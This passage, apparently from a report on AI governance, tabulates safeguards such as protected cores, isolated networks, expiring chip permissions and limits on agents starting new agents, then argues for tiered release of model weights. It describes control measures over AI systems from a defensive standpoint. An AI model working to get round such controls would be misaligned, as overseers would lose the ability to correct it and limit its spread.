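| Hardwired weights | The task is stable, tampering is a serious risk, and customers can wait months for a repair |
| A protected core | An agent changes itself too often for people to review every change, and people outside it can still correct the core |
| Tamper-resistant training or data filtering | The developer intends to publish the weights, the loss of ordinary ability is small, and no equally capable unprotected model is available |
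| Isolated networks and strict limits on outgoing data | A theft could cause severe harm, and the model is well ahead of anything a thief could download |
| Approved chips and permissions that expire | The model has to run on customers' premises, and they can tolerate an interruption if renewal fails |
| Limits on starting new agents | The agent can run programs or buy computing power, and its task needs few helpers |

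*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release instead of treating all models alike, with the results of a rigorous risk assessment determining how open each model should be. A developer could first offer a model through its own servers, then give outside researchers deeper access, and publish the weights only after testing versions without safeguards.

When a developer delays publishing a model's weights, researchers and small companies must wait to use them. But the developer can still publish the weights later, whereas it cannot take them back once they are out, so a delay is justified while tests could still change the decision. Once tests show that the altered model adds little to what people can already download, continued secrecy does little for safety, and the benefits to research and competition favour publication.
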